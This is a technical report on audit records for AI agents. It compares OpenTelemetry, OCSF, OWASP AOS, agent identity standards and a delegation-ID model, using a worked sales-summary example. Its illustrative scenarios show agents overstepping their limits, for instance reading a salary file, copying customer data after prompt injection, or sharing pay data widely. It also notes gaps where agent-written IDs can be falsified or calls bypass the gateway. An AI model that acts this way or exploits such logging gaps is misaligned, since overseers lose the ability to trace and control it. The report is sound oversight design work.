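AOS divides an agent's work into steps, such as a message, a tool call request, a tool call result or a retrieval from memory. OWASP's *AOS tracing with Open Telemetry* maps each step to a span. Steps are nested under a conversation turn, and turns under a span for the whole run. AOS also has a step for an autonomous trigger, which records the event that started an agent when no person asked it to run. None of the five GenAI spans is specifically for such triggers.

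The result is valid OpenTelemetry data, but it differs from the GenAI conventions in three ways that affect a search:

| | GenAI conventions | AOS |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model names | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.request.model` | `agent.name`, `llm.model.name` |
| One tool call | One span | A request span and a result span |
| Inputs and outputs | Off by default | Required, with sensitive values hashed, shortened or removed where necessary |

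An AOS event should also include the agent's reasoning, meaning the model's explanation for an action. OWASP gives both `agent.thought` and `agent.reasoning` as example names for this field, so two products could follow the guidance and still record the explanation under different names.

#### The mapping to API Activity

OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* records agents' actions under class 6003, API Activity, and gives three full examples. The first two describe an agent querying a customer database, and the third describes a planning agent handing a task to another agent. In all three, the acting agent is a `user` with type 99, OCSF's code for "other", and the text label "AI Agent". The model and the reasoning go under `unmapped`.

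The examples use fields inconsistently. The first has `tools/call` as the API operation and puts the tool's name under `unmapped`, while the second has `database_query` as the operation. The first puts the session under `unmapped`, while the second uses the standard field `actor.session`. `metadata.correlation_uid`, which is meant for linking related events, holds the tool call's ID in the second and the trace ID in the third. A rule written for one example would therefore miss the others.

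The third example also records the planner as a user but the agent receiving the task as a network endpoint. In the sales task, `year-comparer` would appear as an endpoint when the first agent started it and as a user three seconds later when it queried the database, so a search for it as a user would miss the event that recorded its start.

All three examples give the activity ID as 1, with names such as "Agent Tool Use". In API Activity, 1 means Create, so a SIEM that relies on the number would count each database query as a creation. The examples also give the OCSF version as 1.0.0, which predates the `ai_operation` profile, so the model is under `unmapped`.

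OWASP has since taken on a broader project, the Agent Control Standard (ACS), which adds rules for controlling agents while they run. A May 2026 launch announcement on Business Wire described ACS as a vendor-neutral, open-source specification, and according to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* it is now part of OWASP's GenAI Security Project. A copy of the ACS repository retains the AgBOM and the tracing in OpenTelemetry and OCSF, which strongly suggests that ACS is the successor to AOS. The ACS roadmap lists software to convert ACS records into either format as future work, so users who want the conversion have to write it themselves.

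### One query as a span and as an event

The sub-agent's query in the sales task is a good test of such a conversion. If the task ran on 5 October 2026, the GenAI conventions would produce roughly this span by default, again with shortened identifiers:

```
name          execute_tool query_customers
trace ID      0af7
span ID       06
parent ID     05
kind          INTERNAL
start         2026-10-05 09:14:17.0 UTC
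end           2026-10-05 09:14:18.6 UTC
status        unset

gen_ai.operation.name   execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name        query_customers
gen_ai.tool.type        datastore
gen_ai.tool.call.id     call_19f2
```

The event below follows OWASP's mapping, with the activity corrected to Read and the model moved into the `ai_operation` profile:

```json
{
  "category_uid": 6,
  "class_uid": 6003,
  "activity_id": 2,
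  "type_uid": 600302,
  "time": 1791191657000,
  "severity_id": 1,
  "status_id": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "version": "1.8.0",
    "profiles": ["ai_operation"],
    "product": {
      "name": "span-converter",
      "vendor_name": "Example"
    }
  },
  "actor": {
    "user": {
      "name": "year-comparer",
      "type_id": 99,
      "type": "AI Agent"
    },
    "session": { "uid": "conv-207" }
  },
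  "api": { "operation": "query_customers" },
  "src_endpoint": { "hostname": "analytics-host" },
  "ai_model": {
    "ai_provider": "example-provider",
    "name": "example-model"
  },
  "trace": {
    "uid": "0af7",
    "span": {
      "uid": "06",
      "start_time": 1791191657000,
      "end_time": 1791191658600
    }
  },
  "unmapped": {
    "gen_ai.tool.type": "datastore",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_19f2"
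  }
}
```

The parts of the record fare very differently:

| Fact | Result of the conversion |
|---|---|
| Tool name, start and end times | Map cleanly |
| Trace ID and span ID | Map cleanly |
| Model | Maps cleanly since version 1.8.0, but comes from a different span |
| Agent | Changes meaning: it becomes a user |
| Conversation | Changes meaning: it becomes a session, which in OCSF is normally a login session |
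| Status | Changes meaning: "no error recorded" becomes "success" |
| Type of activity | The converter has to infer it |
| Tool type and call ID | Survive only under `unmapped` |
| Parent span | Lost, because OWASP's example has no field for it |
| Query arguments, result and stated reasoning | Missing from the default span, so there is nothing to convert |

Recording the agent as a user is the most serious change. Security teams write many of their rules about users, and they typically respond to a suspicious user by suspending the account. But `year-comparer` has no account of its own, and suspending the shared `svc-analytics` account would stop everything else that uses it. Neither the event nor the span mentions `svc-analytics`, and the event also has no field for the employee who asked for the summary.

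The activity is a guess because the span shows only that the tool works with a data store. A tool called `query_customers` presumably reads data, but the converter needs a list that assigns an activity to each tool, and someone has to keep it up to date. OCSF also requires a severity value, which the span lacks. The 1 in this event means "informational", and the converter would probably have to give the same value to a harmless query and a theft.

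A converter has to get the agent, the conversation and the model from other spans, which causes a delay. Software normally exports a span when its step ends, so a parent arrives after its children. The query ended at 09:14:18.6, but the span that names `year-comparer` ended at 09:14:35. The converter would have to hold the query for about 16 seconds to fill in the agent's name. That wait is tolerable here, but an agent that runs for an hour could delay an alert by an hour. Copying the agent's name and conversation ID onto every span, as Honeycomb requires, avoids the wait.

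The SIEM would then also have two records of one query, because the database has already sent its own event under `reporting_ro`. The new event has a different class and user, so an analyst still has to pair the two by time. The pairing is more useful than before because one event now identifies the sub-agent and leads to the full trace.

### Whether agents need a format of their own

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud security, argues that agents need a dedicated telemetry architecture. OWASP instead extends formats that security teams already use. In describing the AgBOM, it says that good bill-of-materials standards already exist. It chose OCSF so that agents' events would work with existing SIEM tools and appear alongside conventional events.

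The conversion somewhat supports a dedicated design, because facts specific to agents came through worst. An agent is not a user in the usual sense, a conversation is not a login session, and the chain from parent to sub-agent disappeared. Data under `unmapped` reaches the SIEM, but each producer can arrange it differently, which recreates the naming problem a common format is supposed to solve. A format designed for agents could define an agent, its parent and its reasons for acting from the start.

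But a new format would not recover most of what the conversion lost. The arguments, the result and the reasoning were missing because the instrumentation had not captured them. The agent's name was hard to obtain because it was on a different span. Organisations can fix both problems by changing what their instrumentation records, whichever format they convert the data to.

A separate format for agents would also divide their events from those of the systems they use. The file store, the database and the chat service also serve people and ordinary software, so they are unlikely to adopt a format made only for agents. Their events would stay in OCSF or the suppliers' own formats, and the security team would still need a converter to compare an agent's record of a query with the database's.

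OCSF's recent history also supports extending the existing schema. When OWASP wrote its examples, the schema had no place to record the model. Version 1.8.0 added one, and no one had to replace their SIEM. Adding an object for AI agents, with fields for the parent agent and the account in use, could fix the worst of the remaining problems in the same way. AWS reported in March 2026 that the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry had begun working together to bring security and operational data closer together, but it gave no date for a result.

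The case for a dedicated architecture is stronger for storage. OpenTelemetry already recommends keeping sensitive content apart from production traces. An organisation could similarly keep complete traces in a separate system and send the SIEM only a short OCSF event for each tool call, linked to the full trace by its trace ID. For the sales task, the SIEM would hold four short events and the separate system would hold 12 full spans. This arrangement needs an agreed OCSF description of an agent, which does not yet exist, but not a new format.

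## How does a record establish which agent acted?

The converted event gives `year-comparer` as the user, but that is only the name a developer wrote in the agent's code. If another developer reuses the code for a new agent and forgets to change the name, every record of the new agent will carry the old agent's name. A dependable record needs an identifier that some system other than the agent has checked. Readers also need to know exactly what the identifier refers to.

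### Name, version, instance and credential

"Which agent" can mean four things, and records often merge them:

| | In the sales task | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `sales-summariser` | To find the agent's owner and purpose |
| Software version | A release of the code, with its model and instructions | To find other agents with the same fault |
| Running instance | One process on `analytics-host` | To stop the copy that misbehaved |
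| Credential | Token `tk-88` for `svc-analytics` | To cut off access |

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of agent identity standards, similarly separates the trained model, the agent's configuration, the running process and the authority that someone has delegated to it. Terminology varies between products. Microsoft uses "agent instance" for a deployment with its own registered ID, whereas here an instance is a single running copy.

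Suppose two employees ask for a sales summary at the same moment, and two copies of the agent start work. Both use `svc-analytics`. The file store sends these events to the SIEM:

```
09:14:05  svc-analytics  read Q3_sales.xlsx
09:14:05  svc-analytics  read salaries.xlsx
```

One of the two copies opened a salary file it had no reason to open. Each copy's trace has a `read_file` span that began at 09:14:05, but neither span includes the file name, because tool arguments are not recorded by default. The identity log may show two tokens, but the file store did not record which token came with which request. The three records therefore don't show which copy read the file or which employee it was working for.

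Even if the sales agent had its own account, each copy would need a separate token, and the file store would have to record the token's ID with every access.

Shared credentials appear to be common. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for software.

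### Identifiers that the agent writes

Code in the agent's own process can set `gen_ai.agent.id` to any value. The attribute is good enough for debugging, where engineers mainly need a consistent label, but it is poor evidence in a security investigation because an attacker who controls the process can falsify it.

The receiving system writes an authenticated identifier into the record after checking a credential that the agent's software presents. To appear under another agent's identity, the software would need that agent's credential.

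In A2A, an agent can publish an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, address and skills, and its operator can sign the card. The signature shows that nobody has altered the card since it was signed. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party confirms the contents, so an operator can sign a false description.

A credential also identifies only the software that holds it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the agent choosing an action, the user who requested the task, the runtime holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be separate. If one runtime makes calls for 20 agents with a single credential, the credential authenticates only the runtime, and the agent's name is again just a label.

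### From a credential to a record

SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying running software. It gives a process an ID that looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://example.com/agents/sales-summariser`. An administrator registers this ID in SPIRE, the reference software for SPIFFE, along with the conditions a process must meet to receive it.

When the sales agent starts and requests its identity, SPIRE checks the process against those conditions, which can include the operating system account, a fingerprint of the container image (the packaged software) and details of the cloud machine. If the process passes, SPIRE issues an SVID, a short-lived certificate or signed token that contains the ID. Another program on the same machine can't obtain the agent's SVID just by requesting it.

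How much a SPIFFE ID establishes depends on the conditions a process must meet to receive it. Checking the container image's fingerprint links the ID to one build of the software, but not to instructions that the agent downloads later or to a model that another company hosts. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity, the identity of a running process, can distinguish thousands of copies of one agent. With SPIFFE, the administrator must register something that separates the copies, because identical copies otherwise meet the same conditions and receive the same ID. `year-comparer` has no SPIFFE ID of its own because it runs inside its parent's process, and it would need to run as a separate process to get one.

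The agent can use its certificate to open a connection in which each side proves its identity to the other. If a proxy sits between them, the connection ends at the proxy, and the next system can identify only the proxy. WIMSE, an IETF working group, addresses this with proof tokens that travel with the request. The agent uses its private key to sign the details of each request, including the method, address and time. Someone who steals a proof token can't use it for a new request without that key.

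None of this identifies the employee. OAuth, the usual standard for giving software limited access, can add that. An extension called RFC 8693 lets the agent's software exchange the employee's token, together with proof of its own identity, for a new token. For the first database query, the contents might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://customers.example.com",
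  "sub": "employee-3127",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agents/sales-summariser"
  },
  "scope": "customers.read",
  "jti": "tk-92",
  "exp": 1791191950
}
```

The outer `sub`, short for subject, is the employee. The `act` claim, short for actor, holds the agent's identity. If the agent reused the employee's own token instead, the database would have no sign that an agent was involved. RFC 8693 also allows exchanges that produce a token without `act`, so an organisation has to check what its identity system issues. (An `act` claim can contain earlier actors too, which matters when agents delegate to each other.)

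The record then has to include the identities from the token. A gateway between the agent and the database can check the token's signature, expiry time and intended recipient (`aud`), forward the query, and write an event with those identities. It should ignore any agent name elsewhere in the request.

| Value in the gateway's event | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Employee and agent | `sub` and `act` claims | The identity system signed them |
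| Token ID | `jti` claim | The identity system signed it |
| Tool and time | The request | The gateway handled the call |
| Trace ID | `traceparent` header | The agent's software supplied it |
| Model and version | The agent's telemetry | The agent's software supplied it |

This event has the shared values that the three original records lacked. The token ID links it to the identity log, and the trace ID links it to the trace. The link to the trace is weaker because the agent's software writes the `traceparent` header. In Otsuka and colleagues' description, the signature on a proof token does not cover the trace ID, so a faulty agent could send a valid token with the trace ID of another task.

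The gateway also does not record calls that bypass it. If the agent reaches the database by another route, the only evidence will be the database's own log, where the user is still `reporting_ro`.

The payments company Block runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production, according to Otsuka and colleagues. This is good evidence that a large company can operate these credentials, but it doesn't show that they appear in Block's telemetry.

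### What the identity standards cover and omit

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and rated each standard's readiness for agents. They rated SPIFFE and WIMSE "available", meaning ready for production, and rated MCP, the OpenID Foundation's work and the AIMS draft "partial".

| | Covers | Omits |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and WIMSE | Which running software is connecting | What that software may do |
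| MCP | OAuth 2.1 for connections over the web | Agent identity, by design, and a separate check for each tool |
| OpenID Foundation's work | Tokens with separate user and agent identities, and approval on the user's own device | A way to get approval at the rate agents act |
| AIMS draft | A combination of existing standards that also links each agent to its owner | A finished account of its security risks |

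The survey found that once an agent has authenticated to an MCP server, it can use every tool there. Each tool may keep its own log, but nothing connects those logs to the user's original request. These findings need checking against the July 2026 version of MCP, which came out after the survey.

AIMS, the most ambitious of the four, is an individual submission to the IETF's WIMSE group. It uses SPIFFE to identify agents, WIMSE to carry that identity across several systems, and OAuth to grant access. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the first version, whose security section contained only "TODO Security". Any later versions should be on the IETF's site.

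The main objection in the survey, which applies to all of these standards, is that they authenticate the software that holds a credential but not the model, the instructions or the intention behind the next action. If a malicious document persuades the sales agent to copy customer data, the agent's token remains valid and its identity in the log doesn't change. This is a serious weakness for a system that decides whether to allow the copy, but it matters less for a record, because an investigator still needs to know which agent copied the data, even if someone had manipulated that agent.

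To learn why the agent was open to manipulation, the investigator would also need the model version and the instructions. One proposal in the survey includes a fingerprint of the model and its software in the agent's identity, so that any change to the model invalidates it. A company could do this for models it runs itself, but it can't take a fingerprint of a rented model and has to rely on the version name the supplier reports.

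### NIST's concept paper and what followed

In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US standards agency NIST, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Otsuka and colleagues list its five areas as authentication, authorisation, non-repudiation (evidence that prevents someone from later denying an action), controls on prompt injection, and governance. They call the paper "directional" because it gives no instructions for implementation.

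Comments closed in April, and the paper drew more than 600 responses. NIST has since released a summary of them and now takes feedback continuously, according to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US federal agencies must now use in place of "AI". The change is worth knowing when searching for the project.)

*Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post NIST published in August, discusses weak identity practices. A Japanese trade press article, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, describes several that damage records. When people give an agent their own login, it is hard to tell who acted. Long-lived keys may not properly identify who used them. Agents that run on a laptop under the owner's account are hard to track in a central register. Even human approval can be weak evidence, because people who receive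 constant requests may start to approve them without reading them.

Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should go into a tamper-evident record that it can't change. The sales agent doesn't meet the requirement for a separate identity because it shares `svc-analytics`. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and then a detailed guide in its SP 1800 series.

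NIST argues that many of these problems are decades old and that organisations should build on existing identity standards. In the April survey, Otsuka and colleagues argue that agents need an identity system designed from first principles, because software agents can be copied, behave unpredictably and have no legal standing. NIST's position is stronger on which agent acted. The two copies in the salary example became indistinguishable because they shared an account and the file store didn't log token IDs, and existing standards can fix both problems. The survey's case is stronger on whether an agent stayed within its instructions, because no credential can show that.

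### Agent 365 and Entra Agent ID

Microsoft has built the link between identity and telemetry into a product. Entra is its identity service, and Entra Agent ID is the part that registers AI agents. Agent 365, its service for managing agents, receives their telemetry as OpenTelemetry spans. Microsoft's documentation describes a route that works roughly as follows:

1. The company registers the agent in Entra, and an administrator grants it a permission called `Agent365.Observability.OtelWrite`.
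2. The agent's software obtains an access token from Entra in the agent's name.
3. It sends its spans, with the token attached, to a web address that contains the agent's ID.
4. Agent 365 compares the ID in the address, the ID in the token and the `gen_ai.agent.id` on each span. If they differ, it rejects the request with a 403 error, as Microsoft explains in its troubleshooting guide.
5. Accepted spans reach Microsoft Defender, where security analysts can search them.

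The agent's software still writes `gen_ai.agent.id`, but it can no longer use an arbitrary value. A developer who copies another agent's settings and forgets to change the ID gets an error instead of a misleading record. An accepted span therefore shows that the sender held a valid token for that registered agent, with permission to write telemetry.

If the company also sends the spans to another tracing system, the same attribute gives no such assurance there, because that system may accept any ID. The rule also makes a shared collector harder to use, because the collector would need a separate token for each agent whose spans it forwards.

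#### What remains a matter of trust

Most of the other values on a span are still the sender's claims. Microsoft's attribute reference describes these checks:

| Attribute | Check |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | Must match the address and the authenticated app |
| `microsoft.tenant.id` (the customer organisation) | Must match the address |
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | None described |
| `user.id` (the person who ran the agent) | None described |
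| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | None described |

Agent 365 requires telemetry to include tool arguments and results, so the file name `salaries.xlsx` from the earlier example should appear there. But the agent's software reports this data, and if it omitted the whole call, there would be no obvious gap in the record. Defender has separate event types for tool calls reported through a software development kit, a gateway or an MCP server. If a gateway or server writes its own events, as the names suggest, an analyst can compare them with those reported by the agent's software.

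Agent 365's telemetry provides weak evidence of which employee the agent acted for. If an agent's users sign in through another company's identity service, Microsoft lets the agent pass Agent 365 just a user ID and an email address. By contrast, when an agent acts for a user, an Entra token can identify both, with the user's ID in `oid` and the agent's in `azp` or `appid`, according to Microsoft's guide to token claims. A gateway that checks such a token therefore has better evidence of who the employee is than the telemetry provides. It has to read those fields rather than the `act` claim, which Microsoft's examples don't use.

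Companies create agent identities from a template called a blueprint. According to Microsoft, only the blueprint has credentials, which it uses to obtain tokens for its agents. An administrator can therefore disable all agents created from the same blueprint at once, but someone who stole the blueprint's credential could probably write telemetry as any of its agents with permission to do so. For other companies' management platforms that use their own permissions, Microsoft limits each blueprint to 250 agent identities.

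Registering an agent doesn't distinguish its running copies either. Two processes running the same registered agent send the same `gen_ai.agent.id`, so an analyst has to tell them apart by conversation or trace ID. The subagent `year-comparer` could have its own ID, but its spans would then need their own token and a separate request. Without its own registration, it would have to report its work under its parent's ID.

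Agent 365 provides a free-text field, `microsoft.a365.agent.platform.id`, for the ID of an agent registered in another company's identity system. The application that sends the spans still needs an Entra registration, and Agent 365 verifies only that application's ID, not the agent ID the sender enters.

Entra's audit logs record actions by agent identities as actions by service principals, the category that ordinary software also uses. To find out whether an AI agent made a change, an analyst has to look up what kind of identity the log's object ID belongs to.

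## Can a record show under whose authority an action was taken?

A record can identify the right agent and still not show which request the agent was working on. Suppose the employee gives the sales agent two tasks at once: a sales summary and a list of customers to contact. An access token that names the employee and the agent doesn't distinguish the tasks, because the names are the same for both. An investigator who finds an improper query can't tell which task led to it, or what else the agent did for that task.

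Mishra and Sharad (2026) argue in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that ordinary telemetry can't, in general, show which delegation an action belonged to. They use "delegation" to mean a grant of authority from a principal (a person or service) to an agent. The grant stays the same however many traces the work produces. Mishra and Sharad work for Splunk, a SIEM supplier owned by Cisco.

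### Six events and two delegations

Their example has one agent with two delegations in force at the same time. The agent produces six events:

| Event | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a file in Drive | A |
| 2 | Read a Slack channel | B |
| 3 | Read another file in Drive | A |
| 4 | Read a Confluence page | B |
| 5 | Post a message in Slack | B |
| 6 | Write a file in Drive | A |

Mishra and Sharad offer two ways to divide these events between the two delegations. They can be divided by trace, with trace A under the first delegation and trace B under the second, or by tool, with Drive under the first and everything else under the second. The example contains a mistake, because the two divisions are identical. Events 1, 3 and 6 are the only Drive events and also the only events in trace A.

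A different second division repairs the example:

| | First delegation | Second delegation |
|---|---|---|
| By trace | 1, 3, 6 | 2, 4, 5 |
| By purpose | 1, 2, 5 | 3, 4, 6 |

If the six rows of telemetry are divided by purpose, the agent reads a file and a Slack channel for the first task and posts a message about them. For the second task, it reads another file and a Confluence page and writes the result to Drive. Trace A could contain work for both tasks if the Drive connector started its own trace. The six rows would be the same in either case.

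The general proof doesn't depend on the example, so the mistake leaves it intact. It treats telemetry as a function that takes in everything about the agent's work and returns only part of it:

```
telemetry(events, causes, attributes, delegations, assignment)
    = (events, causes, attributes)
```

The assignment links each event to the delegation it belongs to. The telemetry doesn't include the assignment, so an investigator can't tell one possible assignment from another. If six events are split between two delegations, and each delegation has at least one event, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 possible assignments, all of which produce the same telemetry. Mishra and Sharad call this non-identifiability.

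### Why traces and sessions are the wrong unit

A trace links events by cause and a delegation links them by authority, so their boundaries can differ. In the sales task, the first agent might give `year-comparer` permission to read customer data but not to post messages. The sub-agent's query would then be in the same trace as its parent's work but under a second, narrower delegation. A delegation can also span more than one trace. If the database is down and a scheduler repeats the query an hour later, the repeat may start a new trace even though the employee's original request still authorises it.

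In another of Mishra and Sharad's examples, the number of tasks depends on how events are grouped. An agent reads two documents, searches a Slack channel, posts a draft and writes a report, and each step has its own trace. Grouping the events by time gives one task, grouping by tool gives two, and grouping by trace gives five.

Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why putting a session or task ID on every event fails to show under whose authority an action was taken. Agents running in separate systems start separate sessions, retries can create several sessions for one delegation, and a flat ID can't show that one agent passed authority to another. An organisation could avoid the first two problems by creating one ID per request, keeping it through every retry and passing it to every sub-agent. That ID would in effect be a delegation ID, and it would still need a link from each sub-agent's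 narrower authority to the original grant.

### Whether current formats have the missing field

The proof follows almost directly from its premise, because nobody can recover a delegation from attributes alone if none of them records it. An investigator may also have information that the proof leaves out. For instance, knowing that only one of the two delegations allowed access to Drive would rule out many of the 62 assignments. Such knowledge helps least when one person gives one agent similar tasks, as in the sales example. The result matters in practice only if the formats that organisations use lack a field for the delegation.

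In the April 2026 version, OpenTelemetry's agent spans have no standard attribute for a delegation. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* criticises this omission because the agent's ID, name and version identify the software that ran, but an auditor also needs to know who authorised it and within what limits. A proposed change to OpenTelemetry would add an attribute with two values, `agent` if another AI agent started this one and `direct` for every other trigger. The attribute would show that `year-comparer` had a parent agent, but would not identify the authority that the parent passed on.

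A proposal for Kubernetes, the open-source system for running software across many machines, comes closer. *Observability in Agentic Networking* puts `agent.id` and `user.id` in baggage, and defines `user.id` as the user who delegated authority. It also records the rule that allowed or blocked a call. In one example, an agent tries to delete a customer's data, no rule permits it, and the trace records the refusal under a rule called `default-deny`. But the proposal has no ID for the delegation itself and doesn't link one delegation to another. The employee's two tasks would have the same `user.id` and `agent.id`.

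| | Records | Doesn't record |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI conventions | The agent's software | The person or the delegation |
| Proposed OpenTelemetry attribute | Whether another agent started this one | Which authority the other agent passed on |
| Kubernetes proposal | The person, the agent and the deciding rule | Separate delegations between the same person and agent |
| OAuth token with an `act` claim | The person, the agent and the token's ID | A delegation that outlasts the token |

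The token's ID could serve as a delegation ID if the identity system issued one token per task and no task outlasted its token. A task that runs longer needs a new token, which has a new ID.

Mishra and Sharad accept that a developer can already put a value called `delegation_id` in an OpenTelemetry attribute or in baggage, but they point out that OpenTelemetry would only transport the value. It doesn't define who may create an ID, how to tie it to an authenticated person, or how to handle sub-agents that receive part of the authority. Two tools could share an ID and still describe the same action in different words. If the value is missing, nobody can tell whether the action had no delegation or the software failed to record one.

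These are good reasons to define the field carefully, but the proof does not show that additional rules are needed. A plain `delegation_id`, set correctly on every event, would remove the ambiguity in the six-event example. Additional rules are useful in practice because, without them, organisations would set the ID in different ways and make mistakes that are hard to detect.

### A model built around the delegation

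Mishra and Sharad propose a Common Information Model (CIM) with four requirements. They pair each requirement with an invariant, a rule that must always hold, and add a fifth invariant for records that may serve as evidence.

| Requirement | Invariant | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Every event has a lasting delegation ID | An ID always refers to the same grant of authority | Searches mix actions from different grants |
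| Records keep authority separate from cause | One delegation may span several traces, and one trace may contain several delegations | Retries and sub-agents' actions end up under the wrong grant |
| Delegations passed on to other agents stay traceable | A sub-agent inherits its parent's ID or receives a new one linked to it | Searches miss the sub-agent's work |
| Different tools describe actions and resources alike | The shared vocabulary stays stable | Analysts need a separate search for each tool |
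| (for evidence) | Each ID is tied to an authenticated principal and to the session that created it | A compromised agent can blame its actions on another delegation |

Each new delegation can have a `delegation_parent_id`, which links the delegations into a tree. A search can start from the employee's original grant and include every delegation below it, even when the sub-agents' traces don't connect.

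The shared vocabulary begins with four verbs: `read`, `write`, `share` and `invoke`. A file download and a database query could both be recorded as `read`. Optional fields add detail, such as how sensitive a resource is or whether something left the organisation. Recording these verbs and fields doesn't require access to prompts or the contents of files.

Organisations may add verbs to the four basic ones, but a query that matches only the basic verbs can miss actions recorded under the added ones. One of Mishra and Sharad's own sample records logs a search of a customer database as `search`, and their query for everything a delegation touched would, as written, miss it. An organisation that adds verbs should therefore also record which basic verb each one belongs to.

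#### What the gateway has to do

The model relies on a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway has four duties:

1. Create or check the delegation ID and tie it to an authenticated principal.
2. Attach the delegation to every later tool call, including calls by sub-agents.
3. Translate each tool's own operations into the shared verbs.
4. Write an explicit "unbound/unknown" value when a call arrives without a delegation.

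The last duty is easy to overlook. The nightly reporting job in the sales example also uses `svc-analytics`, but no employee delegates anything to it. Its queries would appear in the record as unbound, so an analyst would know that the gateway had handled them and found no delegation. If the field were blank instead, the analyst couldn't tell whether there was no delegation or the software had lost the ID.

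The gateway also keeps facts it has checked separate from labels supplied by the agent. If the two conflict, the gateway uses its own value and can record the conflict as a possible sign of tampering.

A record can still show the wrong authority in the situation that motivated the model. When the sales agent works on two tasks in one process, only the agent's software tracks which task each query is for. It could attach the wrong delegation ID by mistake, and that ID would still be valid. Mishra and Sharad suggest looking for a delegation ID that appears with two different people, but this check wouldn't catch a mix-up between two tasks from the same employee. Running each task in a separate process, with a credential that works only for that task, would make the mistake much less likely.

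*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), which is unrelated to OWASP's AOS, proposes an architecture for running agents that builds on Mishra and Sharad's result. It adds the rule that a sub-agent's authority must never exceed its parent's. The paper includes no measurements, but the rule is useful because software could check it automatically if each delegation's permissions were recorded.

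### The sales task as one joined record

The company would have to make several changes to produce a joined record of the sales task. It could put a gateway in front of the file store, the database and the chat service, have the gateway create a delegation when the employee makes the request, and run `year-comparer` as a separate process with its own credential.

The record then has two parts. The first lists the delegations:

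| Delegation | Parent | From | To | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `del-51` | none | `employee-3127` | `sales-summariser` | Read files, read customer data, post messages |
| `del-52` | `del-51` | `sales-summariser` | `year-comparer` | Read customer data |

The identity team supplies all of this. The permissions are an addition to Mishra and Sharad's minimal event format, which has no field for what a delegation allows. Without them, the record would show who authorised the agent but not what it was allowed to do.

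The second part has one entry for each action. This is the entry for the sub-agent's query, mostly with Mishra and Sharad's field names:

```
FIELD                        VALUE                  TEAM
time                         2026-10-05T09:14:17Z   operations
event_id                     ev-3                   operations
delegation_id                del-52                 identity
delegation_parent_id         del-51                 identity
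principal.user_id            employee-3127          identity
agent.agent_id               year-comparer          identity
token_id (added)             tk-93                  identity
tool.name                    customer-db            operations
tool.operation               query_customers        operations
trace.trace_id               0af7                   operations
trace.span_id                06                     operations
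trace.parent_span_id         05                     operations
action.semantic              read                   security
action.outcome               success                security
resource.id                  customers              security
resource.sensitivity_label   confidential           security
```

The gateway writes the entry, but each team is responsible for the fields it understands best. The operations team runs the gateway and the tracing, the identity team manages the delegations and tokens, and the security team decides how to classify actions and data. `tool.operation` holds the same value as `gen_ai.tool.name` on the agent's span, and the token ID links the entry to the identity log.

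The database's audit log still lists the user as `reporting_ro`. If the connector adds `ev-3` to the query as a comment and the database logs the full text of queries, an analyst can also match the entry in that log to `ev-3`.

All four actions, in short form:

| Time | Delegation | Agent | Action | Resource | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:05 | `del-51` | `sales-summariser` | `read` | `Q3_sales.xlsx` | Internal |
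| 09:14:10 | `del-51` | `sales-summariser` | `read` | Customer table | Confidential |
| 09:14:17 | `del-52` | `year-comparer` | `read` | Customer table | Confidential |
| 09:14:42 | `del-51` | `sales-summariser` | `share` | Message in a chat channel | Internal |

Mishra and Sharad list three questions that such a record should answer.

A search for `del-51` and every delegation below it shows that the request touched one spreadsheet, one customer table and one chat message. A search for `del-51` alone would miss the second query.

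**Which agent did what?** `year-comparer` read the customer table once. `sales-summariser` did everything else.

**Did anything leave the organisation?** Nothing left through the calls that passed through the gateway, because the only `share` action went to an internal channel. That holds only if the company counts a message as internal even when an outside supplier runs the chat service. The record leaves out the message's text, so it can't show whether the agent copied confidential customer details into the summary.

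An analyst can now start from the suspicious query at 09:14:17 and find the sub-agent, its parent, the employee and the rest of the task without comparing timestamps.

Like a credential, the record doesn't show whether the employee wanted the action. Mishra and Sharad suggest watching for changes in what an agent does under one delegation. In their example, someone asks an agent to summarise quarterly sales. It reads the sales data and searches the customer database, then reads a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a broad Slack channel. An automatic check could flag the new type of data and the first `share` if nobody had since approved wider authority. But Mishra and Sharad didn't measure how many false alarms the check would raise.

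### What the experiments measured

Mishra and Sharad tested how well analysts could reconstruct delegations without the model. They simulated an organisation with 10,000 users, 100,000 agents and a million files. Between 10% and 40% of users had two or more delegations running at once, and only 60–80% of events had trace IDs. The agents followed three work patterns: parallel reads across several tools, teams of sub-agents, and repeated attempts after failures. The main test had 3,000 runs of each pattern.

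The experiment compared three ways of grouping events without a delegation ID:

- **Trace only:** group events by trace ID, or by session or task ID when there is no trace ID. Leave any others ungrouped.
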